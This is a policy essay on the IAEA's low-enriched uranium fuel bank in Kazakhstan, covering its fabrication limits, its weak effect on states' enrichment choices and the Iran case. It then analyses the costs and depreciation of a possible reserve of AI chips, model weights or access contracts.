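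Each assembly has to fit a particular reactor. A common Western type is square and has 264 rods, while the assembly for Russia's VVER-1000, a widely exported 1,000-megawatt reactor, is hexagonal and has 312. The control rods must also slide freely through the frame, and water must flow past new assemblies at nearly the same rate as past the old ones beside them. Engineers vary the enrichment from rod to rod to spread the heat evenly. The national regulator has to approve the fuel for that reactor, so a factory cannot simply divert a batch it made for another customer.

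Few firms make each type. The main suppliers for the VVER-1000 are Rosatom and Westinghouse, an American company that makes the fuel in Sweden. A Chinese factory also makes it under Russian licence for China's own reactors. Rosatom appears to be the only maker of fuel for its newer VVER-1200, which Bangladesh, Belarus, Egypt and Turkey have chosen. These countries are new to nuclear power and have no enrichment plants, so they are the sort of customer the bank's supporters had in mind.

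Under the bank's rules, the buyer must arrange for the uranium to be made into fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* explains that, after payment, the IAEA ships the cylinders to a plant that can do this. The IAEA does not promise that any plant will accept them. Trend's *IAEA establishes nuclear fuel bank* (2010), published the day the Board approved the bank, called fabrication a "bottleneck" for both the bank and the Russian reserve, because the few countries able to make fuel rods might refuse to do so. The British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance does not guarantee fabrication either, since the promise in its model agreement, as the IAEA published it, covers only enrichment services and LEU.

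The Ulba plant can do part of the work on site because it makes pellets and its affiliate makes fuel assemblies. Those assemblies are for Chinese reactors and follow a French design. A country with matching reactors might therefore receive finished fuel directly from Oskemen, if Kazakhstan and the IAEA agreed to the transfer. A country with a Russian-designed reactor would still need to find a manufacturer for its assemblies.

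### Attempts to guarantee fabrication

In 2006 Japan proposed a system that would have included fabrication. Countries would tell the IAEA what fuel services they could offer in an emergency, from mining through conversion and enrichment to finished fuel, and the agency would match a customer that had lost its supply with a new supplier. Governments never set the system up. The schemes they did adopt all deal with enriched uranium, probably because they were worried about enrichment. A country that makes its own fuel assemblies from imported LEU is no closer to a bomb, so donors had less reason to pay for an alternative to domestic fabrication.

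A bank of finished assemblies would also be much harder to stock, because it would need a separate batch for each major reactor type, and some batches would become obsolete as designs changed.

Ukraine and the European Union have made more progress by finding a second manufacturer. Ukraine loaded its first Westinghouse test assemblies in 2005. In 2012, when the assemblies shared a core with Russian fuel, inspectors found damage to some of them, and Westinghouse had to change the design. In 2018 a Ukrainian reactor ran entirely on Westinghouse fuel for the first time, and after the invasion Ukraine stopped buying from Russia. The EU has since put €10 million into a Westinghouse-led project to improve the supply of fuel for Russian-designed reactors.

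Proving a fuel design in one country makes the next country's switch faster. Bulgaria loaded Westinghouse fuel into a VVER-1000 in mid-2024, about eighteen months after signing the contract in December 2022. The design had already been proven in Ukraine, and Russia had not cut off Bulgaria's nuclear fuel supply.

### One Russian-designed reactor, no Russian fuel

Suppose a small country has one VVER-1000 reactor and buys complete fuel assemblies from Rosatom. Russia stops deliveries after a political quarrel, twelve months before the reactor needs to refuel.

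The country may not need the bank's uranium. Urenco or Orano could probably sell it LEU, in which case it would not qualify for the bank. It has lost a supplier of fuel assemblies, and no reserve replaces that. The bank helps only if the Western enrichers also refuse to sell, perhaps because their governments dislike the country too. Those governments might then be just as reluctant to let Westinghouse make the country's fuel.

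The table gives the steps if they refuse to sell LEU but allow a factory in Sweden to process the IAEA's. Only the notice periods come from a treaty, and the other times are estimates.

| Step | Who could block or delay it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask other sellers, apply, get a decision | The Director General; the Board, by taking up a safeguards complaint | 1–3 months (estimate) |
| Sign the supply agreement and pay | The buyer, if it cannot raise the money | 1–2 months (estimate), partly alongside the decision |
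| Give notice of export | Kazakhstan, by querying the papers | At least 90 days for the list and 30 for the route; both can overlap with the steps above |
| Carry the cylinders to Sweden | Russia, or China on the longer route; the Swedish authorities | 1–2 months through Russia, 2–3 through China (estimates) |
| Convert the uranium and make assemblies | Westinghouse, if it has no free capacity; the Swedish or US government | 4–6 months (estimate) once the factory has a free slot |
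| License the new fuel | The buyer's own regulator | Little extra if already licensed; otherwise 12–24 months (estimate), partly alongside fabrication |
| Deliver and load the assemblies | The Swedish government; any transit country | About 1 month (estimate) |

If the regulator had already approved Westinghouse's fuel, the IAEA sent its list to Kazakhstan at the start and nobody obstructed the process, the cylinders could leave after three months. They would travel through China and reach Sweden in month five or six. The assemblies would arrive at the reactor between months ten and thirteen. The operator could stretch its existing fuel for a few more weeks by letting the reactor's power decline, so the country might narrowly avoid a shutdown.

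If the regulator had never reviewed the fuel, eighteen months would be optimistic, and the reactor would probably be idle for at least six of them. A faster IAEA decision would make little difference. The country would also have a problem if Westinghouse had no free capacity, because the bank's rules don't give its customers priority at any factory.

The country would need to make most of its preparations before a dispute with Russia. It could license a second maker's fuel and load a few test assemblies. It could also buy one reload early and store the finished assemblies at the power plant, where they would last for years. The uranium alone would cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and fabrication would add to that. The country would then have about a year's fuel that it could load without depending on the IAEA, Kazakhstan, a transit country or a factory.

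## Whether a guaranteed reserve persuades states not to enrich

The donors put up $150 million so that a power company whose supply was interrupted could still refuel on time, and so that fewer countries would build enrichment plants. On the day the Board approved the bank in 2010, Sam Nunn said that if every country interested in nuclear energy also enriched uranium, the danger would grow "beyond the tipping point", as Horner reported. According to The Diplomat (2019), the intention was that countries confident of their supply would be less inclined to develop their own plants.

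The IAEA is more guarded, and its overview of the bank mentions only "additional confidence" in obtaining fuel. An American official told Horner that discouraging enrichment mattered most to the United States, while some other governments saw the bank as an "insurance policy". A reserve could be good insurance without persuading any state not to enrich.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the bank as a non-proliferation measure has three premises:

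1. Some states want to enrich uranium because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off.
2. A reserve that no supplier controls removes that fear, or most of it.
3. A state that no longer fears a cut-off will buy its fuel and not build a plant.

The fear of losing fuel supplies has some basis in history. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station, then stopped deliveries after Congress set new conditions for customers in 1978. Iran invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but received none of the company's uranium after the 1979 revolution.

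But fear of a cut-off is a poor reason to build an enrichment plant for one or two reactors. A large reactor needs about 200,000 separative work units a year, which would cost $20 million to $40 million at $100 to $200 a unit. A national plant could save at most that amount per reactor each year, and the country would have to pay for the centrifuges, the building and the staff out of the savings. A government worried only about interruptions could buy a reload early and keep it at the power station. If it builds an enrichment plant anyway, it probably has another reason, such as prestige, exports or the option of building a bomb.

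Enrichment makes more economic sense for a country with twenty reactors, but the bank's three reloads would not last it long. The bank is therefore large enough only for countries with little economic reason to enrich.

Supporters could reply that officials who want an enrichment plant for other reasons still need a public justification, and that a credible reserve removes the most respectable one, the fear of losing fuel supplies. Even an insincere government would then find it harder to persuade its own finance ministry or its allies. That seems right, but it means the bank would work more by weakening the public case for enrichment than by reassuring states worried about supply.

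The second premise depends on how much the bank reduces countries' fear of losing their fuel supply. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fox News, that IAEA control was meant to reassure countries worried about a politically motivated cut-off. The bank would give a small country up to three years to find a new supplier. The country would still need a transit country and a fuel factory to cooperate, and the bank doesn't guarantee a factory. A cautious energy minister might conclude that the bank reduces the risk of a long shutdown but doesn't remove it.

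The third premise is the weakest, because a state can have the bank's protection and still build its own enrichment plant. The Board made sure of this to get the bank approved.

### How the votes changed

The IAEA's Board approved Russia's reserve at Angarsk on 27 November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal*. The Board approved the IAEA's own bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan did not take part.

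Horner's country-by-country list of the votes makes it possible to see what became of the opposition.

| Vote on Angarsk, 2009 | Countries | Vote on the bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Abstained |
| Against | Pakistan | Did not take part |
| Against | Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | No longer on the Board |
| Abstained | India, Kenya | In favour |
| Abstained | Turkey | No longer on the Board |
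| Absent | Azerbaijan | In favour |

None of the eight states that had opposed the Angarsk plan voted for the bank. Three had left the Board, which replaces some of its members every year, and the other five voted neither for nor against. Eleven seats changed hands between the two votes, and nine of the new members voted for the bank. A European diplomat told Horner that the new membership was more favourable. Supporters had also lobbied harder after some governments complained that they had too little time to consider the Angarsk plan.

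The objectors had different interests. Argentina and Brazil had their own enrichment plants, Pakistan enriched uranium for its weapons, and South Africa had done so until about 1990. These countries had little need for a fuel guarantee and good reason to resist any suggestion that enrichment was improper. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela had no enrichment plants and seem to have been defending a principle or an option they might want later.

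The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which many developing countries take to include enrichment. Some early fuel bank proposals would have made customers give up enrichment, and Horner found that suspicion of fuel banks persisted after those versions were gone. The objection is partly about fairness, because countries that already enriched uranium would have kept their plants and sold the product, while newcomers gave up the chance to compete.

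Some IAEA members objected even to the word "sensitive", arguing that no one should discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". The IAEA's secretariat answered that the Board had already classed enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive technological areas" in its rules on technical help. Corey Hinderstein of NTI thought the dispute was unrealistic. She said a country could acquire the technology for good reasons, but a later government might misuse it, or the country might export it to another that would.

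### A guarantee with no promise in return

The secretariat responded to the fear of losing rights by dropping any requirement to give them up. Under the paper the Board approved, receiving uranium from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel cycle, and members may establish or expand their own production.

This made the plan acceptable, or at least not objectionable enough to vote against. It also meant that the bank's customers made no promises about enrichment. A country could buy a reload from the bank the same year it opened a centrifuge plant, provided the plant was under safeguards.

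The bank could even make it easier to enrich. Suppose a country with one reactor starts building a small enrichment plant under full inspection. Its fuel supplier stops deliveries in response, and the other enrichers follow. The country has broken no safeguards rule, so it could meet the bank's criteria and use its uranium to keep the reactor running while it finished the plant. The bank would then weaken other governments' ability to use fuel supplies as leverage against new enrichment plants, though not for long, because it holds only enough for three reloads.

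The United Arab Emirates accepted a much stricter bargain. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it bound itself not to enrich or reprocess in exchange for access to American nuclear technology, and Washington may end nuclear cooperation if it does either. The Emirates gave $10 million to the bank, so its government evidently thought a reserve worth having. But it had announced its policy against enrichment in 2008, eleven years before the first cylinder reached Oskemen, and its reactors run on fuel bought through commercial contracts signed with several suppliers in 2012.

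A clause in the bank's rules requiring states to renounce enrichment would probably have failed. The Board would have split, the countries that most wanted to enrich would have stayed away, and a government that signed could have changed its mind later. Without the clause, the bank can influence only governments that were already undecided about enrichment, and it is hard to say how many there are.

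### Ritch's objection

John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA who headed the industry's World Nuclear Association, doubted that the bank would ever have a legitimate customer. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reports his complaint that nobody had described a case in which governments refused fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments but then supplied it through the IAEA.

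The governments that refused to sell do not have to agree to supply anything, because the IAEA already owns the uranium in Oskemen and the Director General can release it without a vote. They could still obstruct the sale through the Board's safeguards agenda, a transit country or a fuel factory, but that would require active steps and be much harder than refusing to sell.

A country that keeps its commitments and falls out with one supplier can usually buy from another. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station, France took over, and China and Russia supplied it later, even though India was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If every supplier refuses a country, the most likely reason is that they suspect it of having a weapons programme. The bank's criteria exclude any state whose safeguards record is before the IAEA Board of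 Governors, so the country that needs the bank most would often be ineligible.

Few countries fall between these two kinds, but Belarus might. It has two Russian-built reactors and is under Western sanctions for reasons unrelated to its nuclear programme. If it fell out with Moscow, Western enrichers might well refuse to sell to it, leaving it a compliant country without a supplier, which is the scenario Ritch said nobody had described. But Rosatom appears to be the only company that makes fuel assemblies for those reactors, and Belarus could make little use of the IAEA's uranium without them.

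Ritch's objection is therefore a stronger argument against the bank as a way to persuade states not to enrich than against the bank as insurance. People insure against unlikely events, but an energy minister deciding whether to build an enrichment plant would ask the same question as Ritch, and might conclude that the bank covers an emergency that hardly ever happens.

### Seven years without a request

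So far no country has bought uranium from the bank in an emergency. In August 2024 Ulba said that nobody had asked for the uranium, according to The Astana Times. The plant does not seem to have repeated the statement since, but other evidence suggests that the position has not changed. In May 2026 The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) still described the stock as 90 tonnes. The bank's fund had revenue of only €0.6 million in 2024, whereas one reload would have sold for at least $43 million. A government may have asked in private and the IAEA may have turned it down.

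Seven years without an emergency are weak evidence about how often anyone will need the bank. If emergencies occurred at random, once a decade on average, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in seven years (e^(−7/10) ≈ 0.50). If they occurred once every three years on average, the chance would be about 10%. The record makes frequent emergencies unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of one every ten years from one every hundred.

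Real disturbances in the uranium trade give better evidence, and there have been several since 2019:

- Ukraine gave up Russian fuel after the invasion of 2022, but it already had Westinghouse as a second source.
- TerraPower, an American reactor company, announced in December 2022 that its first plant would be at least two years late, because Russia had been the only commercial source of the fuel it needed. That fuel is enriched to nearly 20%, and the bank's uranium stops at 4.95%.
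- The coup in Niger in July 2023 disrupted supplies of natural uranium to France, which enriches its own.
- After the American ban on Russian enriched uranium in 2024, Russia restricted its own exports to the United States. American power companies paid more and drew on other sellers.

The market price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and the end of 2024, but buyers could still find ordinary reactor-grade uranium. The emergencies that occurred involved finished fuel, natural uranium or a grade the bank does not hold.

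No public evidence shows that the bank has deterred a government from cutting off a customer, though a government might have decided that a cutoff was pointless with sixty cylinders stored in Kazakhstan. Russia has kept supplying most of its foreign customers since 2022, and the income seems enough to explain why.

The bank is cheap enough as insurance that it doesn't need many customers. If the uranium cost $130 million and the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, holding the stock costs about $5.2 million a year. Running costs of about $0.8 million bring the total to $6 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year and sells its power at $60 a megawatt-hour earns $480 million, so the bank would break even if it prevented one year-long shutdown every eighty years. This estimate excludes Kazakhstan's spending on the bank and any change in the value of the uranium, which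 has probably risen.

No similar sum is possible for non-proliferation, because the benefit would be a plant that somebody did not build.

### Countries that chose to enrich, and countries that did not

Several governments have moved towards enrichment since the bank opened. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, so fear of losing fuel can hardly be its main reason. It wants to develop its minerals, and Iran is its rival. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, the kingdom would build one too as soon as possible.

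South Korea voted for both reserves and is still seeking to enrich uranium. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment there. Fear of a cut-off is a more plausible motive here, because Russia has supplied a good part of South Korea's enrichment. But the country's more than twenty reactors that run on enriched uranium need something like fifteen reloads a year, so the bank's entire stock would last them about ten weeks. South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines, and the bank's rules forbid any military use.

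Kazakhstan itself now plans to build an enrichment plant. Its interest is commercial, because it mines a lot of uranium and would like to sell it in a more valuable form. It has little reason to doubt the reliability of a reserve stored in its own warehouse.

By contrast, Bangladesh, Belarus, Egypt and Turkey have all built or started building their first nuclear power stations without announcing an enrichment plant, as the bank's founders hoped newcomers would. However, all four signed long-term arrangements with Rosatom, which supplies their fuel along with the reactors, and starting a nuclear power programme is demanding enough without developing centrifuges. There is no sign that the bank influenced their decisions. The clearest point in its favour is that no country has taken up enrichment because a supplier cut it off, but that was also true in the decade before the bank opened.

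### Iran

Iran had argued for years that unreliable suppliers forced it to enrich, so the bank should have weakened its case more than any other country's. Iran's experience partly supports the first premise. Besides the Eurodif affair, it had a dispute over fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. In 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help it find new fuel for the reactor, enriched to nearly 20%. Under a proposed exchange, Iran would have sent about 1,200 kg of its LEU abroad and received finished fuel later. The two sides could not agree on the timing, largely because neither trusted the other to deliver. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20% itself.

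A reserve of the right material might have removed that pretext, if Iran had been allowed to use it. The bank could not have done so, because its uranium is not enriched highly enough.

Iran's case is stronger evidence against the argument. Russia had contracted to supply fuel for Iran's only nuclear power reactor, at Bushehr, and began delivering it in December 2007. Iran went on enriching despite this assured supply. Even if Iran doubted that Russia would always supply the fuel, it needed only a reserve for one reactor, but it built an enrichment industry.

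The bank gave Iran no reason to reconsider enrichment, because Iran could not use it. When the Board voted in 2010, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the bank "a new problem, creating obstacles and political tensions among member states", according to Fox News. The Associated Press took this as a reference to Iran's exclusion. Other governments could have offered Iran access in return for limits on its programme, but the bank's rules included no such offer.

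Since then Iran has enriched uranium far beyond what a power reactor needs. Before the strikes of June 2025 it had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, asked in an October 2026 Reuters interview why a country that did not want a nuclear weapon would need fuel at that level. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (PISM, 2026), from a Polish foreign-policy institute, describes Iran's policy as "nuclear threshold status", which means staying close enough to a weapon to build one quickly. A fuel guarantee gives a government with that aim no reason to stop enriching.

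Iran has also changed its explanation. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said the material was for nuclear-powered ships and submarines that Iran plans to build, according to *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж* (Церковный, 2026), a report in the Russian magazine Profil. The bank could not supply a submarine programme, and Rezaei's explanation does not mention unreliable suppliers.

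The 2015 nuclear agreement did slow Iran's enrichment for a time. Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions, and it shipped about 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia in return for natural uranium (Marabayeva, 2026, *Kazakhstan open to hosting Iran's uranium stockpile if nuclear deal is reached*). The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

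By late 2026 the two governments were not close to a replacement. Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume after the Board passed a resolution on Iran's safeguards in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026. Vance's remarks in October hinted that Washington might accept reduced enrichment rather than insist on none, but he might only have been describing first steps towards ending the war (Al-Monitor, *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts*, 2026). On 15 November Iran's foreign ministry said the two sides were not discussing the nuclear details at all, according to the Russian state broadcaster's site (Лаврентьева, *Вашингтон и Тегеран сейчас не обсуждают ограничение обогащения урана*, 2026).

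### What the bank did for Kazakhstan

The bank may have done more to improve Kazakhstan's reputation than to limit the spread of enrichment. In May 2026, Rafael Grossi told the Financial Times about Kazakhstan's offer to take Iran's highly enriched uranium, adding that "we have a place where this could be stored safely". Khodjayev (2026) connects this remark to the bank in *Will US take up Kazakhstan’s offer to host Iran’s uranium stockpile?* Kazakhstan's foreign ministry confirmed the offer on 1 June but made it conditional on all the parties first reaching the necessary agreements.

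Kazakhstan had a record as a careful custodian long before 2019. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1994, under Project Sapphire, it let an American team pack 581 kg of highly enriched uranium at Ulba into 448 barrels and fly it out of the country. In 2015 Kazatomprom supplied Iran with 60 tonnes of natural uranium as part of the nuclear agreement. Hosting the bank also gave Kazakhstan a working relationship with the IAEA and a treaty that negotiators could use as a model.

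The bank could not simply take Iran's highly enriched uranium. Robert Cutler points out in The Times of Central Asia that it has no authority to receive, store or dilute such material, which would need new legal documents, new funding and probably its own building. The material would also need much smaller containers, because a standard cylinder safely holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95%, but a small fraction of that amount at 60% could start a chain reaction.

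Dilution would solve the physical problem. Mixing 440.9 kg at 60% with natural uranium (0.711% U-235) gives about 6.2 tonnes at 4.95%:

440.9 × (60 − 0.711) / (4.95 − 0.711) ≈ 6,170 kg

That would fill four standard cylinders and provide about a fifth of a reload. The dispute would then be over a small amount of ordinary reactor fuel, but Iran would have given up its bargaining power along with the material.

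Trust is the larger obstacle. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group said in RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* that Iran would want a custodian that would return the uranium if the United States broke its promises. He thought only Russia and China would qualify. President Trump had already ruled out both, although DW (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to store the stockpile. Washington would want a custodian that never returned the uranium. Project Sapphire is an awkward precedent for Tehran because the uranium removed from Ulba in that operation went to Tennessee.

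The bank's customers want Kazakhstan only to release the cylinders. With Iran's uranium, Kazakhstan would have to satisfy one party that it would release the material and another that it would not. Khodjayev describes a proposal by Miras Zhiyenbayev, an adviser at a university in Astana, for an escrow in Kazakhstan under IAEA supervision. An escrow needs a rule for when the material goes back and someone to apply it. The Director General can check an applicant to the bank against the safeguards record, but could not expect to rule that the United States had broken a peace agreement without the Board.

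People in Oskemen might also object. An environmental scientist there told RFE/RL he worried about drone attacks, and another local expert said that even the low-enriched stock had caused public concern.

The plan has not reached the stage where these difficulties would arise. The head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee rejected any transfer abroad soon after Kazakhstan made its offer. In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed to a short memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear questions, but they did not do so. On 11 November Rezaei said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Kazakhstan's offer still stands, as far as is publicly known, but Iran has not agreed to send any uranium.

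## What a reserve of AI computing power or model access would hold and supply

Uranium suits a bank because it does not deteriorate and needs little more than a guarded building, but AI has no single ingredient like that. A reserve of AI could hold at least three things, and what it could promise a customer would depend on which it held.

### Chips, weights and contracts

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a company sets in a long computation called training. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both take specialised chips in a data centre, and training the biggest models takes enormous numbers of them. Most users have neither the chips nor the weights, so they send their requests over the internet to a company that has both.

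A reserve could therefore hold:

- chips, in a data centre that stands idle or serves other customers until a member country needs it;
- weights, stored on disks and handed to a member that has chips of its own;
- a contract, in which one or more AI companies promise to run their models for a member that has lost its usual provider.

In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues compare chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants, since both need large investments and can lead to safe or harmful products. In this comparison, training corresponds to enrichment, and a model's weights are something like the enriched fuel. But the chips that run a model can also train one, so a country that received chips from a reserve would gain some capacity to train its own models, whereas receiving LEU does not give a country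 the capacity to enrich uranium.

| | LEU | Chips | Weights | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value in storage | Yes | Loses value as better chips appear | The file stays intact but newer models overtake it | Yes, if it covers the provider's current models |
| Used up by use | Yes | No, but idle hours are lost | No | Only if it sets a limit |
| Can be copied | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |
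| Interchangeable between users | Almost entirely, after dilution | Partly, because software for one maker's chips may not run on another's | Partly, because models behave differently | Partly, for the same reason |
| Needs power, staff and repair | Very little | Constantly, while running | Very little until someone runs the model | Yes, but the provider supplies them |

The main difference between chips and uranium is that computing can't be stored. A cylinder of uranium that no customer needs this year can be used next year, but a chip left idle for a year still uses up a year of its useful life. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) put the price of renting one Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, an idle chip loses about $63,000 a year in rent. Demand for such chips still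 exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so governments would have trouble defending the cost of leaving thousands of them idle.

The owner could switch the chips off and store them in a warehouse, where they would hardly wear out, but they would be useless without a data centre. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that anyone buying used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that there is no idle capacity.

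Sharing the chips would be more sensible. The reserve's operator could rent them out in ordinary times to customers who agreed to give them up at a few hours' notice, and the rent would pay for electricity, staff and repairs. These customers would have to be people whose work could be interrupted, such as researchers running long experiments. The IAEA can't rent out its uranium in the same way, because a customer would use it up.

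Weights are much easier to keep. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, as the individual numbers are called. At one byte each they would fill about three terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Running the model is harder. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least eleven of them, and sixteen in practice because they usually come in servers of eight. At the November rent, keeping those sixteen ready all year would cost:

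16 chips × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.0 million

That is more than the bank's fund spent in 2024, and it would pay to keep one copy of one model ready. One copy can serve many people at once, but not a whole country.

A reserve based on contracts would need no machines of its own, and it wouldn't become outdated if the contracts covered whatever the provider currently sells. Legally, though, it would resemble the British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which contains no uranium and relies on a supplier's government not to interfere. An AI company can promise to serve a foreign hospital, but its government could still block the service. A reserve would have to choose between contracts, which stay up to date but depend on the suppliers, and a stock of chips and weights, which is more independent but starts losing value immediately.

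### How fast a stored model ages

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how quickly that loss happens. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For five benchmarks, standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, they found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over the past three years. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

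Suppose a reserve stores a model today and a member asks for it in two years. If the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold each year, the newest model would by then match the stored model's score for 1/169 of today's price. If the stored model still cost as much to run, the member would pay about 169 times the going rate.

Chips do not lose value that fast. Roodman and Bye say that the price of a given score has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. They must be comparing exponential rates of decline, because they also say it has fallen 54 times faster than the price of electricity, and dividing the 13-fold yearly fall by 54 would imply that electricity got more expensive every year. The price of compute therefore falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year (ln 13 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.43, and e^0.43 ≈ 1.5), or about 2.4 over two years. The rest of the 169-fold fall, a factor of about 72,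 comes from better models, better software and competition between sellers.

An old chip can benefit from most of that because it can usually run a new model. The table shows the cost of the same answer after two years, with the going rate set at 1.

| What the reserve runs | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| A current model on current chips | 1 |
| A current model on two-year-old chips | about 2.4 |
| A two-year-old model on current chips | about 72 |
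| A two-year-old model on two-year-old chips | about 169 |

These figures are rough. They treat prices as costs, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Estimates of the trend also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year, which would make the two-year factor 25 to 100 instead of 169, but the order of the rows would stay the same. A reserve that bought chips and ran whatever good model was available would hold its value far better than one that stored a particular model.

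For the newest models, 169 is probably too low. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is new, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slows steadily, then after two years a model that was the best in the world when the reserve stored it would cost about 350 times the going rate for the same performance.

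Still, the stored model has not become more expensive. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. A reserve that had kept o3 could still offer answers at 30 cents or less, which a doctor with one difficult case would gladly pay. But a tax office that had been asking the newer model a million questions a day would see its daily bill rise from $400 to $300,000. Stored weights would protect people who used AI sparingly, but would be of little use to an organisation whose service depended on AI being almost free.

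For some purposes, an old model also becomes less useful in a way that money can't fix. It will translate a letter as well in 2028 as it did in 2026, but if it protects a hospital's computers, the attackers may be using a model two years newer.

Chips wear out as well. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports estimates of one to three years of useful life, partly because of heat and electrical stress, and partly because newer chips are much faster. Nvidia's GB200, for example, runs models four to five times faster than its predecessor, the H100. But the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), said that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than it was at first, and that demand for running models kept older chips in use. The persistent shortage supports Alpine Macro's point about demand. A reserve could also keep chips that a commercial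 operator would scrap for using too much electricity, since it would run them at full load only in emergencies. Even so, it would have to replace its stock every few years, whereas the IAEA only has to replace its uranium if somebody buys it.

A reserve of fixed size would also shrink relative to total use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and its capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times. At the first rate, a reserve that started as 1% of world compute would be about 0.15% after two years. The bank's uranium will still be enough for three reloads in 2036, because the amount of fuel a reactor needs hardly changes.

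### What $150 million would buy

The donors gave the IAEA about $150 million. At the November rent, that would pay for about 2,400 B300 chips for one year, or 240 for ten years, though rents will probably fall. Spending it on building a data centre instead would not buy much more. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $150 million would build 0.4% of one, which would then cost around $3.6 million a year to run, more than four times what the bank costs now.

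That is far too little to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the whole fund would have covered about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending.

Ordinary use is a different matter. Suppose a country of ten million people lost its AI provider, and each of them asked ten questions a day of a model as cheap as GPT-5.6 Luna:

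10 million × 10 × $0.0004 = $40,000 a day, or about $15 million a year

A reload from the bank would cost at least $43 million. That figure excludes the extra capacity for busy hours and the much heavier computing that agents need, so a realistic cost might be several times higher. Even so, the main obstacle to supplying a small country with everyday AI in an emergency would be finding someone with the chips and the model who was allowed to help.

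### Who has reason to fear a cut-off

The clearest case is China's AI industry. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of the country, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of that route with a rule its Bureau of Industry and Security had announced four days earlier (BIS, 2026). The bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

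According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Significant means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

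The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually goes six months between major releases and thinks the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It also reported that Z.AI had hoped to release its 3-trillion-parameter model by the end of 2026 but may now slip into 2027. The delay is also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another.

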